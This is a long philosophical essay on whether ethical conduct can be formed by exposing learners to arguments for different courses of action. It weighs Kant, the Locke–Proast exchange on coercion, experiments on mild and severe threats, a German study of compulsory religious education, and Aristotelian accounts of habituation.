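# Can ethical behaviour be formed by exposure to arguments for alternatives?

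## What does the claim say?

Moral education is the part of upbringing and schooling that aims at good character and conduct. Philosophers, and later psychologists, have disagreed about whether children become good through rules, punishment, practice, example or reasoning, and in what order. One old position holds that reasoning matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* connects it with Socrates, whose ideals of reasoned inquiry underlie the view that students should learn to seek and weigh reasons and let the result guide their beliefs and actions.

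A stronger version of the claim is that nobody can force good conduct on a learner, but a teacher can form it by exposing the learner to arguments for different courses of action. This version has no single known author, but parts of it appear in Immanuel Kant's ethics, John Locke's case against coercion, John Stuart Mill's defence of hearing opposing opinions, and present-day writing on philosophy in schools. It concerns moral learning, meaning any lasting change in moral judgment, motive or conduct that comes from experience or teaching.

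### The negative half and the positive half

The claim has two parts, that force cannot produce good conduct and that exposure to arguments can. Kant came close to asserting both in *Kant on Education* (1803). If adults punish a child for being naughty and reward him for being good, Kant argued, the child will do right merely for the reward. When he later goes out into the world and finds that goodness is not always rewarded, he will grow into a man who does right or wrong depending on which benefits him. Kant wanted children to act instead on "maxims", the principles a person adopts for his own conduct, and to be able to see for themselves why those maxims are reasonable.

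Kant is hard to cite in support of either half, though. In the same lectures he insists that every breach of school discipline be punished, and he calls compelled obedience "very necessary" because it prepares the child for laws that he will have to obey as a citizen whether he likes them or not. Kant also asks in these passages for an understanding of the reason for a maxim, which differs from hearing a case for its rivals. The wording itself calls for caution, because Kant's former pupil Theodor Rink compiled the book from loose lecture notes, which, according to Liberty Fund's *Kant and Education*, contain no well-formulated body of doctrine.

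Either half could be true without the other. Suppose that force fails. Argument might fail too, and character might grow out of feeling, practice or the company a child keeps. A commenter in *Habituation and Moral Development* (2006), a discussion on a philosophy blog, reads the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius roughly this way: adults should not generally force good deeds, and should first cultivate the child's moral sensibilities, including desires for worthwhile ends. Someone who agrees with Mencius has no commitment to classroom debate. (He also has no commitment to the view that force *cannot* work, only to the view that it is the wrong way to go about things.)

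Even if arguments do form good conduct, force might form it as well. A child whose parents punished her for stealing and a child who discussed at school why stealing is wrong might both grow up honest, and the second child's honesty would not be evidence against punishment.

The negative half of the claim, that force does not work, implies the positive half, that argument does, only if force and argument are the only options. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. Tillson, in *Is all Influence Immoral*, points out that adults cannot raise children without some formative influence on them. Much of that influence, such as example, affection and routine, is neither a threat nor an argument.

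"Force" also needs care. *Coercion as enforcement* distinguishes two approaches to coercion. On the enforcement approach, coercion rests on the power to stop people from acting, through physical force or threats that draw on it. On the pressure approach, coercion is any threat that bears on a person's will and changes what he chooses. A teacher who locks a pupil's phone in a drawer coerces in the first sense, while one who threatens to tell the class an embarrassing story coerces only in the second.

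Neither approach covers rewards, which Kant complained about as much as punishments. The wider term "compliance" means doing what is required because of a threat, a reward or supervision. Internalisation means coming to hold a norm as one's own, so that one follows it even when nobody is watching. The negative half of the claim seems most plausible if it means that outside pressure produces compliance without internalisation.

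Parenting researchers make a related distinction between power assertion, which is discipline by threat, punishment or force, and induction, which is discipline by explaining how an act affects other people. A parent who uses induction normally gives the child a reason for only one course of action, so induction is at most a partial case of what the positive half of the claim describes.

### Two meanings of good conduct

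"Good conduct" can mean doing the right thing, or doing the right thing for the right reason. The standard example comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A merchant charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child. He treats his customers honestly, but he does so because his business depends on it, not out of special affection for them or on a principle of honesty. Kant concludes that the merchant acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. Kant's *Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797) describes this as the difference between the "legality" of an action and its "morality".

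The philosopher J. David Velleman compares two shopkeepers to illustrate Kant's point. One gives correct change to attract customers, while the other would like to shortchange them and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Both give the correct change, but on Kant's view only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth.

Philosophers dispute which reason counts as the right one. Kant accepted only duty, and denied moral worth even to kindness that comes from sympathy. Others accept any motive that responds to what makes the act right, such as concern for the customer's interest in not being cheated. We can mostly leave this dispute open when asking about moral learning, since both sides exclude profit and fear as right reasons.

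If good conduct requires acting for the right reason, the negative half of the claim is close to true by definition. Kant gives the argument in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797). Other people can force me to perform actions that serve an end, but "I cannot be forced to have an end", because having an end means freely choosing it, and a forced free choice is a contradiction. So if doing right for the right reason involves having a certain end, we can know without observing children that force cannot directly produce good conduct.

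The qualification "close to" matters because the argument rules out forced adoption of the end, but not the possibility that forced practice now makes free adoption more likely later. Kant himself allowed for this. He held that a lawgiver may command outward actions that are conducive to the right state of mind, although people will not necessarily make those actions their own end. How many people do so is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

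If good conduct means only doing the right thing, the negative half of the claim is empirical and, at first sight, doubtful. The merchant keeps his prices fair out of concern for his trade, and fear of an inspector would presumably have the same effect. A defender has to reply that such conduct does not last, or does not spread to new situations. Kant argued along these lines that without the moral motive, conformity to the moral law is "only contingent and precarious", because other motives will now and then produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. He cites no observations in that passage to support this prediction about frequencies.

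The prediction must also depend on the setting. Philosophers discussing the case have imagined a market in which honesty is always profitable. The merchant there would be perfectly reliable but still honest for the wrong reason. So evidence that a method makes people reliable does not establish that it gives them good motives, or vice versa.

The positive half of the claim also depends on the meaning. On the first meaning, exposure to arguments has to make people do the right thing more often. On the second, it has to give them the right reason. Arguments contain reasons, so this looks easier, though a learner can understand a reason without being moved by it.

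### Four results that teaching may have

Suppose a pupil finds a wallet in an empty school corridor, with some banknotes and a card with the owner's name inside. Earlier teaching may have changed her judgment, so that she now thinks she ought to return the wallet. It may have changed her motive, so that she wants to return it for the owner's sake or because it is right. It may have changed her conduct, so that she does return it. The changed conduct may also generalise, which means that she applies what she has learned to cases unlike those used in teaching. For example, a month later she might hand back the extra change that a shop cashier gave her by mistake.

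A teacher can achieve one of these results without the others. A pupil may write an excellent paragraph on the duties of finders, then keep the cash in a wallet she finds. Psychologists call this difference between what people judge right and what they do the judgment–action gap. She may instead return the wallet because she has noticed a camera, which improves her conduct but not her motive. Or she may return wallets because her lessons covered them, but fail to apply the same principle to a phone.

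The first of these results uses two further terms, "moral judgment stage" and "motivational internalism". A moral judgment stage is one of six ordered ways of justifying a moral decision that the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described. A person's stage describes the grounds she gives, so a rise in stage is a change in judgment, which may or may not change what she does with the wallet. Motivational internalism is the philosophical view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If internalism is true, a teacher who changes a pupil's judgment always changes the pupil's motives too, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the temptation of the banknotes.

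The strength of the positive half depends on which result is meant. Hardly anyone would deny that arguments sometimes change a judgment. The claim that arguments *form* good conduct is much stronger. It implies a lasting change in what the pupil does, in cases her teacher never raised, and, on the stricter meaning of good conduct, a change of motive as well.

### Four ways of teaching, and a found wallet

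The first teacher uses a rule-based approach, which means teaching conduct by stating what is required or forbidden. She tells the class that anyone who finds lost property must take it to the office. She may add a penalty but doesn't have to, and the rule is coercive only if it is backed by a threat. Kant approved of rules for children. He wanted fixed times for sleep, work and pleasure, and he held that adults should prescribe some duties even when the child cannot yet see the reason for them. He added that the rules must be the same for everyone, since a child who sees others exempted becomes unruly. From the rule, the pupil knows exactly what to do with the wallet, but she won't know what to do about the cashier's mistake unless she works out for herself what the rule is for.

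A second teacher presents a series of short cases. A boy keeps an umbrella left on a bus; a girl runs after a stranger who has dropped a glove. The pupils call each act right or wrong, and the teacher marks their answers without explaining them. This is the supervised approach, which teaches conduct through examples labelled or corrected as right or wrong, without the reasons. It resembles part of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coaching, which combines supervised practice with a diagnosis of where the learner falls short and targeted instruction, but it includes only the correction, not the instruction. When the pupil finds the wallet, she has to judge what it has in common with the earlier cases, and she may have learned the wrong pattern, such as returning things only when the owner is in sight.

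The third teacher relies on habituation, forming character by repeated practice of good acts, usually before the learner can explain them. From the first year of school her pupils take turns looking after the lost-property box, and whenever one finds something, she walks with the child to the office to hand it in. By the time the pupil finds the wallet, handing things in is a habit. Aristotle is the philosopher most associated with this approach. Kant wrote that a long custom of good actions that does not rest on firm principles is neither "armed for all circumstances" nor safe against new temptations. Habituation also complicates the negative half, since a small child's first walks to the office may not be voluntary.

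The fourth teacher asks the class what the finder should do with the wallet. The pupils hear a case for taking it to the office (the staff can trace the owner) and a case for finding the owner directly (offices lose things, and he will be worrying). One pupil argues for leaving it on the floor, because he may come back for it. Another argues for keeping the cash and returning the rest, because he was careless and the finder's family may need the money more. The pupils question one another, and the teacher does not announce a winner. Exposure to arguments for alternatives means that the learner, like these pupils, hears reasons for two or more courses of action, including ones she does not favour, and nobody tells her which to accept.

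Scientific American's *Resistance to ethics instruction* gives a modern account of why this might work. Making decisions in conversation with people who see things differently forces us to work out why we prefer one course over the alternatives. We can then use those reasons the next time we have to decide, as well as to defend what we did. The account depends mostly on this second step, because if the reasons were useful only for defence, the fourth teacher would be training people to argue for their decisions rather than to make better ones.

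Whether she should stay neutral on the cash is a serious question. *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (Michael Hand, 2020) examines a method of classroom philosophy in which pupils build on and challenge one another's ideas while the teacher facilitates. Hand argues that there are decisive reasons for some moral standards, such as the basic prohibitions on stealing and cheating. For these he favours directive teaching, which aims for pupils to understand and accept the justification. He thinks nondirective teaching, which only acquaints pupils with the arguments on each side, suits standards on which the arguments are inconclusive, such as not eating meat. He says that treating every standard as controversial would be "tantamount to deception".

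Hand defines indoctrination as getting people to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument, so a teacher who persuades by good reasons is doing the opposite. This is his response to the usual worry that directive teaching amounts to indoctrination. He also argues that pupils can usefully discuss a settled question, as long as the answer is hard to come by and they do not yet know it.

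In the wallet example, whether the finder may keep the money looks settled, but whether she should go to the office or look for the owner herself is open. A teacher who followed Hand would steer pupils towards the settled answer on the first question and let them decide the second for themselves. Only the second part of the lesson would be exposure to arguments for alternatives in the strict sense. The teacher would also not rely on discussion alone. Hand thinks moral inquiry is important enough to justify making philosophy a compulsory school subject, but he considers moral formation, the cultivation of the right intentions, feelings and habits, at least as important.

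## Can good conduct be forced?

The best-known argument that force cannot produce conviction is John Locke's, which concerned religion. According to Goldie, in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, Christian defenders of coercion relied on a line in Luke's Gospel, "compel them to come in", which Augustine had read as permission to coerce the wayward. Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) gave three reasons why a ruler should not try to coerce religious belief.

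God never gave rulers the care of souls, and the people could not have given it to them, since nobody can believe something on command. A ruler's power is only outward force, whereas true religion consists in "the inward persuasion of the mind". Confiscation, prison and torture cannot change what someone judges to be true, and only "light and evidence" can. Even if penalties did change minds, they would not save more souls. Rulers disagree about religion and at most one of them is right, so in most countries the penalties would push people into error.

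Locke's argument about inward persuasion is the one that bears on moral learning. He accepts that a ruler may teach and reason with people he thinks mistaken, as anyone may, and objects only to the use of penalties. In Locke's view, people who conform without believing gain nothing by it and add hypocrisy to their other sins.

### Proast's reply

In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d* (1690), Jonas Proast agreed with Locke that there is one true religion, that nobody can be saved by it without believing it, and that reason and argument are the only proper means of producing that belief. But he argued that force can still help "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments that would convince them but that they would otherwise ignore.

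Proast thought that most people adopt their religion because of upbringing, admiration for particular people or worldly advantage, rather than reason, and that they usually keep it without reason too. They overrate their own judgement and grow fond of a view because it is theirs. If someone challenges them, they study how their own side defends itself and become more confident than before. Proast thought gentle admonition was useless with people in this state. He proposed laying "Thorns and Briars" in their way, meaning penalties just unpleasant enough to make them ask whether their religion was worth the trouble.

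Proast did not want harsh penalties. He wrote that burning, maiming and starving people usually has the opposite effect, because the victims conclude that a religion imposed by such means must be false, and onlookers suspect that anyone who will suffer so much must have a good cause. He thought the right amount of force was whatever ordinarily gets people of common sense to weigh the matter carefully, but he declined to say how much that is. He gave the right to use it chiefly to the sovereign and, to a lesser degree, to parents, heads of households and tutors.

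Proast's argument is awkward for anyone who holds both halves of the claim about moral learning. He agrees that arguments do the convincing, but he would use force to get people to listen. Schools that teach ethics by discussion rely on something similar. The law requires pupils to attend, so a pupil who would never have sought out the case against her own opinion has to hear it, and if the discussion works, compulsion has helped it to work.

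Locke replied in *A third letter for toleration* that Proast's penalties stop once a dissenter conforms to the national church. He wrote that nothing is easier than to profess something in words, and nothing harder than to bring thoughts and deeds into line with it. A man who attends church to escape a fine has satisfied the law whether or not he has considered any arguments. The penalties would also miss everyone who already belonged to the national church, although by Proast's own account many of them had presumably never examined their religion either. So even if force can make people consider arguments, Proast's penalties were a poor way to do it.

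### Waldron's assessment

Modern discussion of the exchange mostly starts from Jeremy Waldron's *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988). Waldron sets the history aside, asks whether Locke's case could dissuade a would-be persecutor today, and finds it "inadequate and unconvincing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* explains his reasons. Locke's main argument, as Waldron reads it, is that persecution is irrational because force acts on the will, and people cannot change their beliefs at will. This would not deter a ruler who persecutes for a purpose other than changing beliefs, such as keeping the peace. Nor would it deter one who wants converts, because Proast was right that force may change beliefs indirectly. Force can make people look at arguments and keep them from hearing or reading things that might lead them astray.

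Several philosophers have defended Locke by setting stricter conditions for the belief that a persecutor is supposed to produce. Susan Mendus, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, notes that a brainwashed person might sincerely recite a creed and still not count as genuinely believing it. Richard Vernon argues that we want to hold right beliefs for the right reasons, and so would not consent to a system that lets irrelevant pressures influence us. Bou‐Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, holds that Locke's real objection was that coercion cannot give people the right intentions. If these defences succeed, they do so in the same way as Kant's argument about ends, by setting a standard that forced conviction fails more or less by definition.

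*Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* (2015) offers a different defence, arguing that Waldron misread Locke, whose case rested on how victims react. On this reading, persecution makes people distrustful and hostile, and therefore less likely to adopt the persecutor's religion. Proast had conceded this about cruel penalties, so the remaining disagreement is whether mild penalties have the same effect. Evidence could test that, but neither man could settle it by reasoning alone.

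Scholars also dispute whether any of this was central to Locke. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, thinks that both Waldron and Bou-Habib misread Locke, and *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* treats the ineffectiveness of persecution as a supporting point in a theory that rests mainly on other arguments. This dispute matters more for the history of ideas than for moral learning. Proast and Waldron seem to have the stronger case on the argument itself. A threat gives nobody a reason to think a doctrine true, but it can change what a person reads, hears and thinks about, and those things change beliefs.

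### From belief to conduct

Locke's argument weakens further when applied to conduct. It depends on people not choosing their beliefs, but they do choose most of their actions, and a threat gives them a motive to choose differently. Locke himself says in the same *Letter* that fear of punishment should check anyone who violates other people's rights, and that the ruler is armed with the strength of all his subjects to do this. In *A third letter for toleration* he anticipates the objection that the law also required churchgoers to lead good lives, and answers that defenders of toleration have no complaint against such laws.

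So nobody can take the negative half of the claim straight from Locke, but some of his points carry over. Outward conformity is weak evidence of what a person thinks, in morals as in religion, and a child who shares her sweets while her mother is watching may not share them elsewhere. His point about fallible rulers also applies, since a parent or teacher can enforce mistaken standards as effectively as sound ones. And if punishment makes people hostile to a religion, it may also make them hostile to a rule.

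Proast's reply also applies to conduct, where force can work in a further way that his argument did not need. Someone forced to behave well gets practice at it, and the practice may turn into a habit or a preference. School programmes that teach and enforce rules of behaviour rely partly on that hope. The useful question is therefore how a person behaves once the threat has gone, and whether good behaviour lasts better after a heavier or a lighter threat.

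### Forbidden toys

Social psychologists in the United States began to test this with children in the 1960s. In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith (1963) studied 22 nursery-school children aged about four. Each child ranked five toys. The experimenter then put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes while the other toys stayed available. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys away and never come back. Every child did both versions, about six weeks apart.

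The children obeyed both threats, so the two worked equally well in the short run, but they affected the toy's appeal differently. After the mild threat, 8 of the 22 children ranked the forbidden toy lower than before, 10 ranked it the same and 4 ranked it higher. After the severe threat, none ranked it lower, 8 ranked it the same and 14 ranked it higher. The toy also tended to become more appealing when the experimenter simply took it out of the room. This suggests that a toy usually becomes more attractive when it is unavailable, and that the mild threat counteracted this effect while the severe threat did not.

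A change of ranking a few minutes later is weak evidence of a lasting change in conduct. Jonathan Freedman (1965) tested for a longer-lasting effect in *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance*. He used either a mild or a severe threat to forbid boys of roughly seven to ten to play with an expensive battery-powered robot, then left them alone with it. Several weeks later, a different adult brought each boy back to the room for an unrelated task and let him play with whatever was there. About three in ten of the mildly threatened boys played with the robot, compared with more than twice that share of the severely threatened boys.

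Freedman also ran both versions with the experimenter staying in the room during the first session. In that case, the severity of the threat made no difference to the boys' later behaviour. This suggests that the mild words alone did not put the boys off the robot. The important factor seems to have been resisting it without supervision and with little to fear.

The result is less about morality than it sounds, because by the second session nobody was forbidding the robot. Playing with it was no longer wrong, and the boys who left it alone may just have lost interest. Mark Lepper (1973), in *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children*, studied something closer to conduct in the ordinary sense. Some weeks after a forbidden-toy session, second-grade children played a game in which they could win a prize only by falsifying their own scores. Those who had resisted the toy under a mild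 threat cheated less than those who had resisted it under a severe threat. Because the game had nothing to do with the toy, this is some evidence that the effect generalises.

These experiments compare more force with less, although people sometimes cite them as proof that force fails. Even the mildly threatened children had an adult stranger tell them not to do something and say he would be annoyed if they did. The results fit Proast's view that penalties should be no heavier than the purpose requires. They count against severe threats, and also against the claim that no threat can lead to lasting restraint.

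There is also a practical limit, since a mild threat can have this effect only on a child who obeys it. Nearly all of these children did, but they only had to obey for about ten minutes and had other toys to play with. A parent whose child hits his sister every afternoon may need a fairly severe threat to stop him.

### Why a mild threat might last

The first explanation was Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions clash, and that they change one of them to reduce it. A severe threat gives a child an obvious reason to leave an attractive toy alone. After a mild warning the child has a weaker reason, and can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the toy wasn't much good.

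Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the change in attitude without assuming discomfort. It holds that people often infer their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A child who remembers avoiding the toy when she had little to fear may conclude that she didn't want it, or that she is the sort of child who does as she is told. The second conclusion would readily explain Lepper's result, because it applies to a scoring game as much as to a toy. Dissonance theory can also explain the result if the child reduces her discomfort by attaching more importance to being good, but it then needs to explain why she reduced it in that way.

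David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2024) have since cast doubt on the dissonance account in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They repeated a standard experiment with nearly 4,900 adults in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which most of them opposed. The experimenters stressed to some that writing it was their own choice, and instructed others to do it. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group will change their attitudes more, because they have less excuse for what they wrote. The replication found no such difference. However, people who chose to argue for higher fees ended up favouring them more than people who chose to write on a neutral topic, so writing the essay seems to have had some effect.

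The toy experiments depend on the same idea, that the less outside pressure explains an action, the more the person changes to fit it. If this idea fails in a large study of adults, we should be less confident that it explains the behaviour of a few dozen children. Self-perception theory has much the same problem, since it also predicts that people should learn more about their own views from essays they chose to write than from assigned ones. The replication does not contradict what Freedman's boys did with the robot. Children resisting temptation may differ from students writing essays, and the toy results could have some other cause. But the toy studies are small and decades old, and the theory that made them seem part of a general pattern now has weaker support.

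### Lying in two schools

Laboratory threats are brief, but some children live with punishment every school day. In *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty*, Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee (2011) tested 84 three- and four-year-olds at two schools in West Africa, one that used corporal punishment and one that used milder measures such as reprimands. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy and left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter asked whether they had, most of the peekers from the punitive school lied, and significantly fewer of those from the other school did. The children from the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie under follow-up questions.

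If harsh punishment led children to internalise obedience, fewer pupils at the punitive school should have peeked. Instead, they seem to have learned how to avoid getting caught, which is roughly what Kant expected of children who behave well for the sake of rewards and penalties. Alternatively, both groups may have been equally inclined to be honest, but the children at the punitive school had more reason to fear owning up.

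Talwar and Lee did not assign children to schools at random, which seriously limits the comparison. Parents who choose a school where teachers hit pupils may also hit their children at home, and that could be the cause of the lying. The two schools may also have differed in their teachers or in the pupils they admitted. With only one school of each kind, testing more pupils would not have solved this. The milder school also used force, since a reprimand is a penalty, and the study did not test discipline in which adults explain to a child how an act affects others. The study is reasonable evidence that harsh punishment goes together with more lying in very young children, but weaker evidence that the punishment causes the lying.

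### Compulsory religious education in Germany

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from West Germany, in a case close to the one Locke and Proast were arguing about. The 1949 constitution made religious education a regular school subject. The states paid the teachers, the churches certified them, and the lessons followed the doctrine of the pupil's denomination. By the end of secondary school, a pupil had received about 1,000 hours of religious education, compared with 240 hours of physics. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states replaced compulsory religious education with a choice between it and a non-denominational subject usually called "ethics".

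Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, used the staggered reform dates to estimate the obligation's effect. Bavaria changed in 1972, Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia only in 2004, and Saarland never did. For each state, they compared people who started primary school before and after the reform, then compared that difference with the change over the same years in states that had no reform at the time. They used three national surveys with up to 58,000 adults. They found no political pattern in the dates, and religiosity in the reforming states had not been trending differently before the reforms. This design is much closer to random assignment than a comparison of two schools would be, although the reforms were not randomly assigned.

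| Outcome in adulthood | Effect of ending the obligation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | −0.071 | 0.061 |
| Prayer | −0.046 | 0.136 |
| Church-going | −0.066 | 0.022 |
| Church membership | −0.081 | 0.066 |
| Reciprocity | 0.006 | 0.748 |
| Trust | 0.007 | 0.816 |
| Volunteering | 0.007 | 0.792 |

The effects are in standard deviations, except for volunteering, where 0.007 means 0.7 percentage points. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this large if the reform had no effect. The p-values here account for there being only eleven states.

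**Religiosity.** People who went to school after the reform were less religious as adults. The share who called themselves religious fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 52.4 percent, and the share who called themselves very religious fell by 2.2 points, from an average of 10.9 percent. The individual estimates are not very precise, and the one for prayer could easily be due to chance. But the effect was clear when Arold and colleagues combined the four religious measures into one index. Among people schooled in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, the effect on religiosity was more than twice as large. The effect was concentrated in mainly Catholic counties.

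On this evidence, Proast was right about the point that divided him from Locke. A state compelled children to attend lessons in a religion, and decades later some of them believed more strongly than they otherwise would have. The effect went beyond outward conformity, since it appears in what adults say about their own faith. Locke's narrower point still holds, because nobody punished pupils for failing to believe. The state forced them only to attend, and the teaching influenced their beliefs.

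It is less clear that the teaching worked in the way Proast described. He wanted force to bring about a "severe and impartial examination" of both sides, but the 1967 Bavarian curriculum for Catholic religious education never mentioned a non-Christian religion. A section on other religions appeared in the 1979 curriculum, which followed the reform. The old lessons may have worked through repetition, prayer and the absence of other religions, which is closer to the other kind of indirect force, keeping people away from opposing views.

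This could also explain why the reform had an effect even though so few pupils switched. Even now, only about a fifth of West German pupils take ethics or a similar subject. Arold and colleagues think three things contributed: the pupils who switched, the broader content of the religion lessons the rest still attended, and a growing sense that not being religious was acceptable. They cannot separate these contributions with their data.

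The reform had no detectable effect on reciprocity, trust, volunteering, risk-taking or life satisfaction, all of which the study counts as ethical outcomes. The same data show that employment rose by 2.3 percentage points and earnings by about 5 percent, so the surveys could pick up changes outside religion. Critics at the time had feared that ending the obligation would damage pupils' morals, and these results count against that fear.

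These estimates are much weaker evidence on whether force can produce good conduct. Volunteering is the only measure of good deeds, and it is self-reported. None of the measures covers honesty, or what people do when they expect nobody to find out. Also, if the fifth of pupils who took ethics improved by 0.1 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for these estimates to distinguish from zero.

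The bigger problem is that the reform did not remove compulsion. Before the reform, growing numbers of older pupils in the cities had been opting out of religion classes for the free time, and the churches pressed for a compulsory alternative to make opting out less attractive. Afterwards, pupils who opted out had to take ethics. Under the Bavarian syllabus, they were meant to work out their own answers in open discussion of real-life situations. So the study compares two kinds of required moral teaching, one more doctrinal and the other more open.

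The German results on conduct favour neither Proast nor Locke. They are compatible with the position of Proast, who saw no reason to think that toleration would make religion more fruitful in believers' lives, and with Locke's remark that professing a religion is much easier than living by it. Deciding between them would require a comparison with pupils who had no compulsory moral teaching of any kind, and the reforms did not create such a group.

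## What must a learner have before arguments can work?

Proast wanted penalties that would make people listen to arguments, but Aristotle doubted that listening would help most people much. He thought argument improves only those whose upbringing has already taught them to like and dislike the right things. If he was right, a school that offers its pupils only arguments has skipped the most important part of moral learning.

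### Aristotle's case for habit

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that intellectual virtue grows mainly through teaching, while moral virtue, which includes justice, courage and temperance, comes from habit. He says moral virtue can't be innate, because practice never changes what a thing does by nature. Nobody could train a stone to rise, even by throwing it up ten thousand times. Nature gives people the capacity for moral virtue, and habit completes it. They become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building. But a learner also needs a teacher, because practice can produce bad lyre players as well as good ones.

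In *Book 10* Aristotle says that arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble, but are not enough to make people good. Most people, he says, obey fear rather than shame, and have no idea of the better pleasures because they have never tasted them. Someone who lives by his emotions "will not hear an argument that dissuades him, nor understand it if he does". Habit must first prepare the student's soul to enjoy and hate the right things, as a farmer prepares earth for seed.

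A pupil finds a wallet, and a classmate tells her that the owner will be worrying. She learns a fact about the owner, but it gives her a reason to act only if she already dislikes the thought of someone losing his money.

Aristotle therefore disagrees with both halves of the claim about moral learning. He thinks argument has little effect on most people, and that emotion generally yields to force rather than argument. He also thinks a good childhood is not enough, because adults have to keep practising what they learned and need laws to hold them to it. He prefers law to the orders of a father or any other individual partly because people hate a person who opposes their impulses, even when he is right, but do not find the law burdensome.

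He offers this as common experience rather than the result of an inquiry, and it may be circular. If the only sign that a person had a good upbringing is that he responds to arguments, the theory can never be shown to be false. To test it, we would have to identify the relevant habits or feelings first, then see who responds to argument.

### How practice might teach

It is not obvious how doing just things could make anyone just, rather than merely used to doing them. *Aristotle on learning to be good* (Burnyeat, 1980) gives the most influential answer, starting from Aristotle's contrast between "the that" and "the because". A learner has "the that" when he knows that certain actions are noble or just, and "the because" when he understands why. Aristotle meant his lectures to teach "the because" to people who already had "the that".

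On Burnyeat's reading, a child begins by taking someone's word for it that sharing is just. An adult then guides her into sharing, and by doing it she discovers that what she heard was true. She still can't explain why it is true, but she has made the judgment her own. Valuing an action for its own sake partly means enjoying it, and a person learns to enjoy just actions for being just only through time and practice. Someone who has learned this enjoyment can say "it is just to share my belongings" and mean it in a way that someone who has only heard and believed it cannot.

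A child who wants all the sweets, however, gets little pleasure from handing half of them over. If she enjoyed sharing because it was just, she would already have the attitude that practice is supposed to give her. Aristotle promises only that a disciplined life will stop being painful once it is customary, which is less than enjoyment. On a rival reading, learners improve mainly through the pain of shame and later regret at what they did. That reading seems closer to Aristotle's remark that most people respond to fear and not to shame, which suggests that the people argument can reach are those with a sense of shame.

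On both readings of Aristotle, the learner needs a feeling about her own conduct before an argument about it can work, so it matters little here which reading is correct.

### Is there a paradox?

The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters thought this order of learning created a puzzle, which he called "the paradox of moral education" in *Reason and Habit* (1974). He wrote that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Moral education should produce people who think for themselves, but it has to begin by training them to do as others do, and that training seems likely to prevent independent thought.

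This is not a logical paradox, as Graham Haydon has argued (reported in Harðarson, 2021, *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*). There is no contradiction in saying that a person was once trained and now reasons. Children, for example, learn their first language by imitation and then use it to disagree with the people they imitated. Peters himself regarded the puzzle as ultimately empirical, as Curren (2013) notes in *Motivational Dimensions of Moral Learning*.

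The paradox also appears only if habit is understood narrowly. Nancy Sherman, whose work Curren discusses, argues that the passage to maturity would be mysterious if moral practice were mechanical repetition. But in good practice an adult coaches the child, talking with her about what she sees in a situation and what she might be missing, much as a violin teacher gets a pupil to hear her own playing. Julia Annas adds that a learner who can only copy her teacher has not acquired the skill, because new situations call for something the teacher never did. To go beyond copying, she has to understand the purpose of the teacher's way of doing things, and that requires reasons.

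Even the order of habituation and teaching is less strict than Peters's image of courtyard and palace suggests. Aristotle says that habits prepare the ground for teaching, which some scholars take to mean that habituation must finish before teaching starts. Vigani (2024), in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, replies that he can't have meant this, since he also says that habituation continues through adult life. Any teaching must then happen alongside it. She adds that if habituation involved no teaching, learners would need only enforcers, yet Aristotle says they need teachers.

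Locke had already proposed a way for habit to lead to reason. He describes a drunkard who sees his health and estate wasting away and still goes to the tavern at his usual hour. Locke concluded that knowing the greater good does not move the man until he feels uneasy without it. But people can hold off acting on a desire long enough to examine it, and the examination may produce a new and stronger desire. As Harðarson reads him, Locke thought this ability to pause comes from upbringing. A child who has never had to submit her will to other people's reason will hardly submit it to her own later. Yet Locke did not want parents to wait until the habit was complete before reasoning with their children. He thought children understand reasoning as early as they do language, and that they like adults to treat them as rational.

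Locke's account suggests a more modest requirement than Aristotle's. A learner must be able to stop and consider, and must care about something the argument can appeal to. Locke relied on the love of praise and the dread of disgrace to supply that concern, and described them as a stock on which to graft true morality later. The danger is that the child never acquires true morality and grows into an adult who only wants a good reputation.

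Curren's version of the puzzle is harder to dismiss. If the perceptions and feelings a person acquires in her upbringing limit her ability to criticise the morality she was raised in, nobody raised within a moral system can be sure from the inside that it isn't defective. If they don't, critical thinking may also undermine the feelings that make her put morality first, and she may decide to profit from breaking rules that other people keep. He tentatively suggests making giving and taking reasons one of the habits that children acquire. They would then come to see themselves as both moral and devoted to the truth, and making an exception of themselves would conflict with that self-image.

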